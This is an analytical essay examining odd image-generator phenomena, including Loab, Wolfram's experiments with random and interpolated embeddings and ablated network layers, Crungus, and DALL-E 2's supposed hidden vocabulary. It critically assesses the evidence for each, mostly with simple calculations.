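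### Can words lead to Loab?

Swanson called Loab "an emergent island in the latent space" that people don't know how to find with text. She seems to have meant the space of embeddings, since she described an image prompt as a way to search it with one's own vector. Her claim about text makes sense only for prompts that describe what to draw, because a text prompt, "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1", did lead to Loab.

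The thread reports no serious attempt to find such a prompt. Swanson could have tried "sad older woman with long dark hair and red patches on her cheeks" a few hundred times, in different wordings, and counted how often the face appeared. She might have found many women of the same type but never quite the same one. That would prove little, because no ordinary description picks out one particular stranger's face either, and we don't conclude that the stranger is a concept people lack. Loab had no name before April 2022, but the journalists who wrote about the pictures described them without difficulty.

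Testing newer models can't settle the question either. Swanson told Waite that future generators would train on people's pictures and memes of Loab. If a recent model draws the face when someone types "Loab", it may have learned the name from the captions on those images.

### Is the face close to violent imagery?

In the thread, Swanson attributed the violence to an "emergent statistical accident" that had placed something about the woman next to gory imagery in the model's learned representations. Her evidence was that combining Loab with harmless pictures often produced violent ones. She told Waite, more cautiously, that it was "not uncommon" for the figure to reappear injured.

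Outsiders don't know how often the violent images appeared. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* (2022) notes that many of the prompts are unknown, as is the number of milder pictures Swanson left out. According to The Premier Daily, she said that she had "embellished the creepiness" but described the process and the phenomena accurately. She also told The Mary Sue, in *Meet Supercomposite, Creator of The AI Demon Loab*, that she had not touched up the images in the main story. Because she also withheld the most disturbing pictures, the published set may understate how bad the worst ones were and still greatly overstate how common violence was. She also soon began mixing Loab with three or four other pictures at a time, any of which could have contributed to the violence.

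If a proper count did show a lot of violence, the most likely reason would be the appearance of the first published picture, which has blacked-out eyes, a reddened face and a scarred neck. If pictures like that come mostly from horror films in the training data, a generator given one will tend to add other elements of horror. Photographs of real people with similar features would then have much the same effect when combined with the glass tunnel image, so the effect would not be specific to Loab.

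According to this explanation, the violence comes from an association the model learned between a kind of face and horror. Some critics of the thread understood it the same way. Smithsonian Magazine reports that one accused Swanson of "stigmatizing disability", and another thought the pictures showed how badly our culture treats people it considers unattractive. Swanson agreed that the AI had "made an association it shouldn't have", and said that Loab looked to her like an average person, "just really sad".

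### Attempts at replication

Swanson had not named the tool when PetaPixel wrote about her in January 2024. She said in 2022 that she did not want to start a trend of people making gory pictures with it. She also said that the software had since changed, so the exact technique no longer worked.

Other people tried to generate Loab anyway. A user called Blursed, who posted in the Hugging Face discussion *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1*, typed the logo prompt into a public demonstration of Stable Diffusion and did not get Loab. The demonstration ignored the "::-1" and drew what the words described, so this attempt didn't test the negative prompt. Someone replied that the notation belongs to Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and that Swanson had used Midjourney, but gave no evidence. In another discussion, *“LOAB :: -1” in the flesh*, started by SVSUKE, a user reported failing with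 both Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. That user may have been typing the name "Loab", which was not how Swanson originally got the face.

On the other side, Schroeder's *Loab is ‘an emergent island in the latent space’* reports that a fellow AI artist claimed to have been "around for the original creation of loab". In Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?*, Swanson said that Loab exists in several models. She told PC Gamer only that the pattern seemed to hold in several, perhaps because they all used CLIP, and that she had not experimented much.

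Swanson's most specific remark concerns a version of Stable Diffusion that the programmer Justin Pinkney had released days before the thread. It takes a picture as its prompt instead of text, and she wrote that it recognised Loab "extremely consistently". Anyone could have checked this, because Pinkney published the code and the model. But the result would show only that a second model can reproduce a distinctive face from a picture of it. To show that the second model already contained Loab, someone would have to generate the face without using a picture of it as the prompt.

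### Loab as a ghost story

Even Swanson said that Loab "isn't really haunted, of course". Pfefferkorn and Sunde (2023), in *‘Haunted’ AI*, ask why so many people enjoyed talking as if it were. They use the idea of "imagined affordances", abilities that people project onto a technology. For example, when the Australian broadcaster ABC wanted to interview Loab, it had the language model GPT-3 answer in character, although GPT-3 had no necessary connection with the pictures.

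Pfefferkorn and Sunde compare Loab with spirit photography. In the 1860s the American photographer William Mumler sold portraits in which dead relatives seemed to appear. Many of his customers had lost family in the Civil War. People thought of the camera as scientifically accurate, which made the ghosts more convincing. Loab's story similarly involves an expert who uses a technical procedure to reach a hidden world. The undisclosed tool helps preserve the mystery, since nobody can check how the images were made. Priegnitz's *The Ghost in the Machine* likewise treats Loab as a new internet legend in the tradition of cursed images and objects.

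Pfefferkorn and Sunde also question how the pictures have been described. They find the figure in the first published image highly androgynous, with stubble on its lip and jaw, yet Swanson called it a woman and the press followed. When later pictures put Loab in violent scenes with children, commentators tended to see a murderous mother, though the same pictures could show someone grieving. Pfefferkorn and Sunde see this as part of an old habit of portraying older or unattractive women as monsters. They note that Crungus, a male monster that people had found earlier with the image generator Craiyon, got less attention. This one comparison can't establish that gender was the reason, because Crungus also lacked Swanson's storytelling.

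Their essay does not try to explain why the generator drew this face, and they say anyone can only speculate about it. But the essay does weaken the evidence in the thread, because nearly everyone who looked at the pictures had first read Swanson's descriptions of them as "the same woman" and "horror".

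## Wolfram's images from between and beyond prompts

Wolfram's experiments of July 2023 are much easier to check than the search that led to Loab, which nobody can repeat because Swanson never named the tool. Wolfram used Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and published working notebooks that record prompts, random numbers and step sizes. The notebooks show which of the model's inputs changed from picture to picture, and readers can use them to test some of the essay's claims about how much of the space of possible images is unexplored.

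### Between a dog and a cat

The simplest experiment mixes two prompts. In Wolfram's *AlienImages 15 sequence*, the code converts "A dog" and "A cat" into text embeddings and combines them as

embedding = x × cat + (1 − x) × dog

for 12 evenly spaced values of x from 0 to 1. The starting noise stays the same, so only the embedding can account for differences between the pictures. Wolfram shows the results without comment and then continues past the cat, where things "start becoming quite weird".

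When x exceeds 1, the line continues past the cat. The formula can also be written as dog + x(cat − dog), which has the same form as the guidance formula, so values of x above 1 exaggerate whatever distinguishes the cat embedding from the dog embedding. No prompt produces the result. On a line from an aeroplane to a cat, even the images between the two ends were strange, with parts that might have been wings, a hat or ears.

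The prompts "A dog" and "A cat" are unusually easy to mix. CLIP reads a text from left to right, so the rows for the start marker and for "A" are identical in the two embeddings. Only the last two rows, for the animal and the end marker, change along the line between them. The duck and rabbit prompts that Hu and colleagues mixed match in the same way. Schaerf's dog and astronomer prompts presumably did not, so their average combined unrelated words in the same row, which may be why the midpoint was a picture of a room. Even when mixing works well, a phrase like "a cross between a dog and a cat" usually describes the result.

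### Cat island

Wolfram's best-known pictures come from moving away from a single prompt, "A cat in a party hat", in random directions. The prompt's embedding has eight rows of 768 numbers, one for each of the six words and two for markers. The code in Wolfram's *AlienImages 08* draws two random vectors of the same size, taking every number from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. It then adds x times the first and y times the second to the embedding, with x and y each running from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. This gives a grid of 121 pictures with the cat in the middle.

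Wolfram calls the region of recognisable cats around the middle "cat island", and describes some of its cats as "perhaps demonic". The hats without cats and the abstract patterns lie beyond it, and he found much the same arrangement in other planes. Pictures near the centre tend to look like photographs, and those further away like toys or illustrations.

These moves seem to be large compared with the embedding itself. The notebook prints 22 of the 768 numbers in the first row of the cat's embedding, and they all lie between −0.49 and 0.19, with a typical size of about 0.23. A single step on the grid adds random numbers with a typical size of 0.2, nearly as large as the originals. This row belongs to the start marker and is the same for every prompt, so every picture on the grid except the central one comes from an input that the denoiser never received in training. But the pictures near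 the middle still show cats, so the denoiser can tolerate considerable random change to the embedding before the subject disappears.

Wolfram describes the islands as roughly spherical, meaning that they extend about equally far in every direction. Random planes can't establish this, because in a space of 6,144 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√6,144, or 0.013. If cat island had a long, narrow peninsula along which the cat grew older, for example, a random plane would almost certainly miss it.

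Some directions in the embedding do have a clear meaning. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that "a photo of car" fits sports cars, new cars and crushed cars equally well. It reports directions in the embedding that change the meaning of the picture while the prompt and starting noise stay fixed. A step in one of these directions leads to another describable picture, while a long enough random step leads to a hat with no cat. Wolfram's maps are accurate about most directions, but they leave out the few that continue to produce describable pictures.

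### How small is the island?

Wolfram estimates that each island takes up about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, of the whole space, which has 2,304 dimensions in the essay's account. This sounds as if describable pictures were unimaginably rare. Suppose, though, that the island and the space are both balls, with radii r and R. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power n, so the island's share is

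share = (r / R)ⁿ.

For an island to fill a share of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of a ball in 2,304 dimensions, r/R has to be 2^(−2000/2304), or about 0.55, so the island would stretch more than halfway from the centre to the edge. On a flat disc, an island with the same ratio would cover 30 per cent of the area. In the 2,304-dimensional ball, even an island reaching 99 per cent of the way to the edge would fill less than a ten-billionth of the volume. The tiny share comes almost entirely from the number of dimensions, so we can infer little from it about how far one has to go from a prompt before the pictures stop making sense.

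The whole space doesn't have an edge either, because the numbers in an embedding have no upper limit. Someone has to choose its size, R, and doubling R divides the island's share of the volume by about another 10⁶⁹⁴. Wolfram is right that describable pictures occupy very little of the volume, but so would almost any finite set of regions in so many dimensions, whether the rest held unnamed concepts or nothing of interest.

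It is also unclear where the figure of 2,304 comes from. It equals 3 × 768, the size of the embedding for a one-word prompt such as "cat" with its start and end markers. It also equals 24 × 24 × 4, which could be the size of a small compressed image. In the cat island notebook, Wolfram varied the text embedding and kept the starting noise, which has 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, fixed. But the embedding of this prompt has 6,144 numbers, and one line of output gives the random vectors 70 rows, or 53,760 numbers, apparently left over from another run. The notebooks don't explain the discrepancy with 2,304. Perhaps Wolfram worked out that figure for a shorter prompt. With 6,144 dimensions, a share of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ would mean an island that reached 80 per cent of the way to the edge.

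### What random embeddings produce

To make 58 pictures without a prompt, Wolfram filled 70 rows of an embedding with Gaussian random numbers and drew fresh starting noise for each picture. He sorts such pictures into types but doesn't count how many belong to each, so the frequencies below are only impressions.

| What the picture shows | How common | Wolfram's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform textures of repeated simple elements, with irregularities | The commonest single type | Structure of the network |
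| People with wrong faces, often in pairs or groups | The commonest identifiable subject | Bodies have a consistent layout; perhaps also our social habits |
| Torsos without heads | Strangely common | Fashion photographs |
| Landscapes | Some | |
| Cityscapes | Occasional | |
| Interiors | Rarer still | |
| Apparent objects that nobody can place | "Lots" | Possibly alien to us |

Some pictures consisted of lines or dots, like an impressionist painting. Even the most lifelike ones tended to look painted rather than photographed. This may be partly because people accept loose outlines and inconsistent shadows in a painting but see them as faults in a photograph.

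Wolfram also looked at the training data, since some of the explanations involve it. Stable Diffusion learned from images in LAION, a huge collection of pictures and captions from the web. Wolfram drew 100 random entries from a file of 939,123 and used a search tool to retrieve a matching picture for each. The sample mixes everyday scenes with staged promotional photographs. A sample of this size can show that a kind of image is common, but not where any particular generated torso came from. It also doesn't explain why people stand out more than food or furniture, which are also common on the web. Wolfram suggests that objects vary more in structure, while nearly every body has a head, a trunk and arms in the same arrangement. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it.

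How wrong the faces look may depend as much on viewers as on the model. In some working notes, Wolfram wrote that faces look so weird because we are more sensitive to them, and the essay adds that other parts of the pictures are wrong too. A cliff as distorted as the faces might still look like an ordinary cliff.

Wolfram explains the textures by convolution, which calculates each number in its output from a small block of neighbouring numbers in its input, using the same weights at every position. If nothing in the embedding makes the network treat one part of the picture differently from another, the same local rule can produce the same kind of element everywhere. The working notes compare many of the results to cellular automata, grids of cells that repeatedly change colour according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Small diffusion models have since provided better evidence of how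 much such local rules can do. Wolfram's own pictures can't separate the effect of convolution from that of the training data, which contains many fabrics, walls and patterned backgrounds.

The objects that nobody can identify are the best candidates for unnamed concepts, and they resemble the indeterminate images on Artbreeder. In his notes on the random pictures, Wolfram asks "What prompts is it closest to?", but he doesn't answer the question in the essay. If a search over prompts found that "glazed pots on a market stall" gave almost the same picture, the objects would have an ordinary description after all. If no prompt came close, the picture could still be an error, but we would at least know that viewers hadn't just failed to think of the right words.

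### Switching off parts of the network

The denoiser that Wolfram altered has about 860 million weights and 992 layers, most of which only rearrange or combine numbers. Wolfram's *General Initialization* picks out the 391 layers with trainable weights: 184 linear layers, 109 normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through, and 98 convolutional layers. Wolfram set the weights in one of these layers to zero, generated the cat in a party hat, and repeated this for each of the other 390.

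Removing a module often made little difference, and might change only the cat's expression. Other removals changed the style of the picture or the cat's position, sometimes giving it anatomically incorrect paws. Some left a very odd-looking cat, or no cat. A few removals, including those of the first and last modules on the list, produced only noise.

The design of the network explains both extremes. Many blocks in a U-Net add their output to their input, so if a block outputs zeros, its input passes through to the next one. But if the layer that outputs the noise estimate is set to zero, the estimate is zero at every step. The software then subtracts nothing, and the starting noise remains at the end.

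Wolfram saw no obvious relation between a module's position in the network and the effect of removing it. This is compatible with Schaerf's finding that different layers do different jobs. Schaerf's swaps gave the later layers realistic activations, while zeroing a module can give them combinations of activations that never occurred in training. A strange result might therefore come from losing the module's contribution or from how the later layers process the unfamiliar input, and removing modules can't distinguish these causes.

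Removing several modules at once usually made the pictures stranger, until they ended in apparent randomness or a blank. Replacing a module's weights with random numbers had much the same effect as zeroing them. Wolfram also altered the whole network gradually:

new weight = (1 − p) × trained weight + p × random weight.

*StableDiffusionSynthesize*, the software by Sargsyan and Murzin that Wolfram used, includes an example in which p rises from 0 to 15 per cent in steps of 1 per cent. The cat faded away in very similar ways in Wolfram's three runs of this kind. Wolfram also multiplied all the weights by a steadily smaller factor, and then by a steadily larger one, which made the pictures "a bit psychedelic".

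These changes are sometimes more abrupt than the changes in the weights. Wolfram compares them to a simple calculation that starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with a·x·(1 − x). When a is 2.9, almost any starting value ends up at about 0.66. When a is 3.1, the result alternates forever between about 0.56 and 0.76. As a increases smoothly past 3, the behaviour changes from one final value to two. A denoiser also applies the same network repeatedly, so a slight change in its weights can sometimes switch the final picture to something quite different. A sudden change from a cat to an unnameable shape therefore doesn't indicate that the network has crossed from one concept into another.

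Artists have continued to experiment in this way. The artist and legal scholar Primavera De Filippi reports that in his series *Weapons of Mass Distraction* (2026), Mario Klingemann suppresses activations inside a model to avoid the attention-seeking look of current AI images.

### Alien minds and unnamed concepts

Wolfram calls the trained network "human-aligned" and describes an altered one as an alien mind, whose "mental imagery" we can inspect. This is part of his larger theory of the "ruliad", his name for the combined result of all possible computations. In this theory, every mind views the ruliad from its own position. Human minds are close together, animal minds are further away, and alien minds are further still. A concept is something that can move between minds without changing, much as a particle can move through space.

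This suggests testing for concepts by altering the network a little and checking whether people still recognise a cat or a hat in the picture. Wolfram did this by eye and pointed out that a trained classifier would do it better. The test could also work for forms that have no name. If the same odd object turned up in several networks that different groups had trained separately, that would be much stronger evidence that it is a concept than if it appeared in only one. Wolfram's experiments can't provide this evidence because they all used one trained network and altered versions of it.

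Wolfram nevertheless thinks it "quite possible" that the AI has invented something with a rich inner structure that would make sense to us if we had a way of talking about it. A general translator between such a mind and ours would need more computation than minds like ours can do, but we might still pick out particular regularities we had missed. The altered networks are poor evidence for this. Training adjusted the original weights to fit billions of images, so those weights contain regularities. The random numbers that Wolfram mixed in afterwards had not been fitted to anything, so they could not contain a discovery. A network trained from the start on quite different material, such as ultrasound scans or radio signals, might be a better example of an alien mind.

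The random embeddings avoid this problem because they leave the trained network intact. But Wolfram concedes that they reveal a "human-aligned" space of concepts rather than an arbitrary one. The space is anchored to human concepts and extends between and around them, which is why so many of the pictures resemble people. It is hard to take his talk of alien minds literally when the headless models in odd clothes, for example, are distorted versions of online shopping photos.

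In *What If We Had Bigger Brains* (May 2025), Wolfram described interconcept space more cautiously, as places where we could have concepts but don't yet. For example, people could invent words for all the detailed patterns of clouds but have never needed to. Wolfram says that a human language has about 30,000 common words and that today's networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", meaning clusters in their internal activations. This version of the claim is easier to investigate because researchers can look for the clusters directly instead of inferring them from strange pictures.

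In the later essay, Wolfram also raises the main doubt about his own claim. The clusters might be useful abstractions, or they might be "incidental examples of compression" that matter only at one place in one network. His example of a useful abstraction is "big cats", which is useful because we can make general statements about all big cats. The unplaceable objects of 2023 don't yet meet this standard, since the only general statement anyone has found to make about them is that they are hard to place. The textures come somewhat closer, but the most informative general statement about them is that convolution probably produces them, which describes the network rather than anything it has learned about the world.

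Wolfram is also sceptical that there could be a robust continuous range of concepts, such as "cat and dog and everything in between". Concepts that people can combine and pass on seem to be discrete. If that is right, most points on the line from dog to cat are not concepts, even though each produces an image.

### Random numbers as abnormal input

Stable Diffusion's denoiser trained only on embeddings that CLIP produced from text. The rows in these embeddings are related, because each one reflects the words before it. The numbers in Wolfram's random embeddings are independent, so they lack the relationships that the denoiser learned to use, and the resulting pictures may simply be errors.

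Images generated from random embeddings can still look like ordinary images in other ways. To make guidance possible, the denoiser is trained on some images without their captions, so it also learns what images in general look like. When the embedding is nonsense but the starting noise is normal, the denoiser can still produce plausible lighting, colours and body parts, but nothing organises them into a particular subject. On this account, the pictures' statistical resemblance to real images is not evidence that the random embedding represents anything.

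The objection has limits, because an abnormal input doesn't always lead to a meaningless picture. The pictures near the centre of cat island came from abnormal embeddings, as did Artbreeder's mixtures of mushroom and pug, yet people can describe them easily. The result depends on how far the input lies from those the denoiser can handle, and prompts are not the only guide to where those are.

*Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives one way to map the embeddings from which Stable Diffusion is most likely to generate pictures like those in a training set. The method starts with a training image and the embedding of its label, such as "dog". It then adjusts the embedding until the denoiser estimates the noise in that image as accurately as possible, with a penalty that keeps the embedding within bounds. Repeating this for every image in the set produces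 a cloud of embeddings. Probably few of them correspond exactly to any prompt, because they come from optimisation rather than from a sentence, yet they represent ordinary pictures. Wolfram defines interconcept space by the lack of words for what a picture shows, so it is smaller than the set of embeddings that no prompt produces. Someone could measure how far the embedding of each picture on Wolfram's grid lies from such a cloud and check whether people start to disagree about what the pictures show as the distance increases.

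Researchers have also sampled unusual embeddings for practical reasons. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) drew embeddings from unlikely regions to make photorealistic pictures of things outside a given set of training images. Its method relies on the assumption that the further an embedding lies from the normal ones, the more the picture will differ in meaning. But an outlier in this sense can still be easy to describe. If the training images are all of dogs, for example, a picture of a teapot is an outlier.

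A commenter on Wolfram's essay suggested training a network until randomly chosen embeddings always gave pictures that people could interpret. If this worked, interconcept space would vanish from the model, even though people would have gained no new concepts or words. The amount of interconcept space in a model would then depend on how its developers trained it, so it could not measure how much human language leaves out.

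### Newer models

De Filippi described similar territory in 2026, based on several years of making art with AI. Her software combines Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX-Schnell, a newer and faster generator, and moves through them using vectors and reference images. She divides the territory into concentric bands, with familiar things that prompts can reach at the centre. The next band contains slightly unfamiliar but legible forms, such as figures with an extra limb or objects halfway between two identities. Further out are forms that she thinks the model composes by its own logic, and beyond those is noise.

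This closely resembles cat island, but it isn't an independent measurement. De Filippi gives no distances or counts, and a picture made with three models and some reference images can't show where the bands lie in any one of them. She also writes that the forms in the third band no longer reflect the training data. Confirming that would require searching the data, and Wolfram's torsos suggest that training images can leave clear traces even in regions that no prompt reaches.

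De Filippi gives two reasons for the size of the central band. The first is preference tuning, in which developers adjust a finished model according to people's ratings of its pictures. This makes the output converge on what the raters liked, and she blames it for the glossy style that people call slop. Second, she argues that a prompt can never reach something that nobody has named. This claim is too strong, because a long enough description can pick out a thing that has no name, as when someone describes an unfamiliar tool to a shopkeeper. The first reason seems better founded, and it implies that the central band could be narrower in a newer model for reasons unrelated to vocabulary.

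De Filippi is enthusiastic about this kind of exploration and calls it a political act, but she says the results are mostly "either ugly or dull". She says that pictures that are both new and meaningful are rare, and that most of the forms out there "do not deserve our attention". If the outer regions were densely filled with unnamed concepts, an experienced artist should not have to discard nearly everything.

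Nobody seems to have published a count of what random embeddings produce in a newer model. Wolfram's experiment would need some adapting, since Stable Diffusion XL, for instance, has two text encoders and therefore more than one list of numbers to randomise. An empty prompt would make a good comparison because it is a normal input for any model trained with some captions deleted. If its pictures were as hard to describe as those from random embeddings, abnormal embeddings could not fully explain the difficulty.

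The nearest thing to such a count is *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston, 2025), which studies what Midjourney does when a prompt contains terms unknown to the model. Midjourney always returns a picture, and sometimes it returns what the researchers call a default image, one that closely resembles its responses to many unrelated prompts. The researchers first searched by hand and found prompts that triggered default images. They then analysed more than 750,000 pictures by computer and found the same defaults recurring.

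Unrelated prompts that Midjourney can't use produce nearly the same picture at least some of the time. We would expect unrelated pictures if such text sent the model to random places in a vast interconcept space. An unnamed concept could also make a picture recur, but a simpler explanation is that the model produces one of a few default pictures when the text provides too little guidance. Midjourney's developers don't publish the model, so outsiders can't check whether these prompts have similar embeddings or whether very different embeddings lead to the same picture.

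## Nonsense words, unreachable images and captions passed back and forth

De Filippi claims that a prompt can never reach something nobody has named. This bears on the wider question of how far language limits what an image generator can show, and counting can answer part of that question.

### How many prompts there are

Stable Diffusion 1 reads up to 75 tokens of a prompt and adds a start marker and an end marker, which gives the 77 rows of its text embedding. The vocabulary holds about 49,000 tokens, so the number of full-length prompts is about

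49,000⁷⁵ ≈ 10³⁵².

Shorter prompts hardly change the total, because each token removed leaves 49,000 times fewer possibilities. Nearly all of the 10³⁵² are gibberish.

Each prompt gives a single point in the continuous space of embeddings, which has 59,136 dimensions, and these points cover the space very thinly. Splitting the range of each dimension into a high half and a low half divides the space into 2⁵⁹¹³⁶ cells, or about 10¹⁷⁸⁰². Even if no two prompts shared a cell, they would occupy at most one cell in 10¹⁷⁴⁵⁰.

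However, we can learn little about pictures from the gaps between prompts. Within his cat island, Wolfram could use random numbers to shift the embedding considerably and still get a picture of a cat, so one prompt can represent many nearby embeddings. One prompt also gives a different picture for each draw of starting noise, so the number of prompts doesn't limit the number of pictures.

A short description can also single out a thing that has no name, because words combine. Suppose each phrase in a description of an unidentifiable object rules out nine in ten of the remaining candidates. Twelve such phrases would leave one candidate in 10¹². Real phrases overlap and rule out less than this, but combining them still narrows the candidates. Viewers of the shell-like BigGAN image had no noun for it, but one of them wrote "robot-looking swan", which excludes most objects.

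The generator can also make a prompt fail. Text after the 75th token has no effect, and the model may not respond to a phrase as a person would. A failed prompt may therefore mean that the language lacks words for the image, or that the model can draw the image but doesn't connect it with those words. Only the first would support the idea that some images lie beyond human concepts.

### Crungus

If there were new things in the gaps between real words, nonsense words might be a way to find them. In June 2022 the comedian and voice actor Guy Kelly typed "Crungus" into DALL-E Mini, a small free image generator soon renamed Craiyon. It repeatedly drew the same kind of hairy, monstrous humanoid. According to TweakTown's *AI creates images of new horrifying demon*, Kelly said he had made the word up, and he asked his Twitter followers whether anyone could explain the pictures.

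A model of this kind can process any made-up word because it splits the word into smaller pieces, called tokens, that appeared in real words during the text encoder's training. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary is full. A common word such as "cat" ends up as one token, while a rare word stays in several pieces.

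Kelly suspected that the ending "-rungus" was responsible, because the singer of the heavy metal band Gwar, who performed in a monster costume as Oderus Urungus, looked a good deal like the pictures. Kelly also wondered whether the model associated the word with orcs. Other people thought of Krampus, the horned figure of Alpine folklore, but "Krampus" gave different pictures, which shows only that the two words are not interchangeable. The pieces of "Crungus" could still resemble pieces of many monster names, leading the model to draw an average sort of monster.

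Nobody has established where the Crungus came from. It recurred across many pictures, as an unnamed concept should, but "hairy humanoid monster" describes it well enough. A later version of Craiyon reportedly stopped drawing it, which suggests it was an accident of one trained network. The word itself may also have played a part, since English speakers asked to draw a Crungus would probably draw something ugly too.

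### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

A few weeks before Crungus, *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) made the more ambitious claim that DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released that spring, had a vocabulary of its own. The model was bad at drawing text and often filled signs and subtitles with gibberish. Daras and Dimakis asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used the gibberish in the picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. By repeating the farmer prompt, they also found "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced insects and other pests. Joining the last two phrases with "eating" produced some pictures of birds eating bugs.

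The paper makes two claims that need separate evidence. One is that certain nonsense strings reliably produce a particular kind of picture. The other is that the lettering in DALL-E 2's pictures comes from this vocabulary, so that the farmers' subtitles referred to vegetables and birds.

The bird phrase is good evidence for the first claim. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst who doubted much of the paper, tried it and got birds every time, according to IFLScience's *Text-to-image AI has created its own secret language, researcher claims*. The other phrases were less dependable. Daras and Dimakis report that the insect phrase produced insects about half the time and mostly other animals otherwise. Even the bird phrase sometimes gave them flying insects when they asked for a different style. Finding any string that worked consistently took a lot of experimentation. Hilton also found that adding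 words such as "3D render" could change what a phrase produced.

The second claim is much weaker, and other researchers quickly challenged it, according to Vice's *Image-generating AI keeps doing weird stuff we don't understand*. Daras and Dimakis had also asked for two whales talking about food, then used the text in the resulting image, "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", as a prompt and got seafood. When Hilton repeated the original request, the first pictures had no legible text, and a later one contained "Evve waeles", which he took for nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He concluded that the original result was luck. The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) agreed that the bird phrase was no hoax but called its connection with the lettering spurious, since DALL-E 2 produced different "secret words" every time. He said the model assembles letters and parts of letters that roughly resemble the requested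 text, but can't combine them precisely enough to spell.

The lettering was also hard to read. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* reports that many characters were so distorted that the researchers had to interpret them. They also had wide freedom to decide what counted as a match. The farmers were supposed to be discussing vegetables, and when one phrase produced pictures of birds, Daras and Dimakis suggested that birds were interfering with the vegetables. Soil, tractors, rain or rabbits would have fitted a conversation between farmers equally well. A better test would collect lettering from pictures on 20 subjects, type it back in, and ask people who did not know which subject each piece of lettering came from to match the new pictures to the subjects. Repeating the test with random strings that DALL-E 2 had never drawn would show how often such matches occur by chance.

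Daras and Dimakis conjecture that a nonsense phrase can mean "bird" because its embedding happens to lie close to that of the real word. There are about 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters, so even if only one in a billion had such an embedding, there would be about 10¹⁹ of them. But Daras and Dimakis tried far fewer than a billion strings, so something must have improved the odds of finding one. The most likely reason is that nonsense phrases can contain fragments of real words. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* notes that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name of the swift family, and that the training data included plenty of text in languages other than English. A string that begins with the same fragment as the name of a bird family is more likely to have an embedding close to that of "bird".

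The Conversation adds that this can't be the whole explanation, because removing single characters from the phrases corrupted the pictures in very specific ways. It also raises the possibility that people are sharing only the most striking results, since DALL-E 2 can't reject a prompt and draws something for every string. Simonen and colleagues later found something similar in Midjourney, where unrelated prompts with unknown terms could produce the same few default pictures.

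If DALL-E 2 did have a hidden vocabulary, it consisted of new words for vegetables, birds, insects and seafood, which already have names. It is therefore not evidence of things that people have no words for.

### Blended nouns and invented words

*Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, by Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), examined the space between words more systematically. They made 1,000 random pairs from a list of 1,000 common, easily pictured English nouns, and turned each noun into an embedding with the prompt "a photo of a [noun]". For each pair, they mixed the two embeddings in a proportion between 10 and 90 per cent, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew ten pictures from the mixture.

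Software then used CLIP to score how well each picture matched each of the two nouns, and counted a noun as present if the score exceeded 0.15. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which at least two of the ten pictures passed.

| Share of noun A in the mixture | A present | B present | A and B in the same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 100% | 14% |
| 30% | 41% | 100% | 35% |
| 50% | 95% | 91% | 62% |
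| 70% | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| 90% | 100% | 27% | 26% |

At the midpoint, 62 per cent of pairs counted as producing blends, but a pair needed only two blends in ten pictures to count, so blends may have been a minority of the pictures. The blends took two forms, both of which can be described in a few words. Mixing "calf" with "cave" gave a calf in a cave, a scene that someone could photograph. Mixing "armour" with "spider" gave an armoured spider, where one noun supplied the body and the other the surface.

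The detector found at least one of the two nouns for all but one of the 1,000 pairs. Across all proportions, it found A for 73.2 per cent of pairs, B for 73.8 per cent, and both, though not necessarily in the same picture, for 47.1 per cent. The share with at least one noun is therefore 73.2 + 73.8 − 47.1 = 99.9 per cent. The detector may have reported some nouns that weren't there, and up to eight of the ten pictures for a pair could still have shown something unidentifiable. Even so, the result is very different from Schaerf's, where the midpoint between a dog and an astronomer was a room. That is probably because the prompts here varied only in the noun.

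Matsuhira and colleagues then turned to invented words. Psycholinguists have found that people tend to associate a nonsense word with real words that sound like it, and the researchers wanted pictures that would match those associations. Stable Diffusion has no access to pronunciation, so they replaced its text encoder with one that they had trained to place an invented word near similar-sounding real ones. "Broin" landed near "brain" and "bone", and "blour" near "flower" and "flour". (Their main example, "calve", is actually an English verb, but the method handled it as a cross between "calf" and "cave".)

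They tested 242 invented words that lay roughly midway between their two nearest nouns. The pictures showed the nearest noun for 88 to 96 per cent of the words and both nouns for 55 to 71 per cent, depending on how they converted the encoder's output into a full embedding. The highest figure came from a setting that exaggerated textures and made the pictures very abstract, and they warn that their detector is prone to false matches on abstract objects.

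The pull towards known nouns was deliberate here, so we can't infer from the result what an ordinary generator does with "blour". But it shows that the denoiser can turn an input with no dictionary meaning into a fairly sensible picture when the embedding lies among familiar ones. Fragments of spelling in "Apoploe" may have accidentally placed its embedding near familiar ones, as this encoder is designed to do using sound.

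### Pictures a model can draw but a prompt cannot get

Prompts sometimes fail to produce pictures that are easy to describe. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) studied why in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, using training data they made themselves. Each image shows two coloured shapes on a black background, one partly covering the other. There are three possible shapes and three possible colours, and the two shapes in an image always differ in colour, which gives 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations. The standard training set has 1,000 images of each combination, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square".

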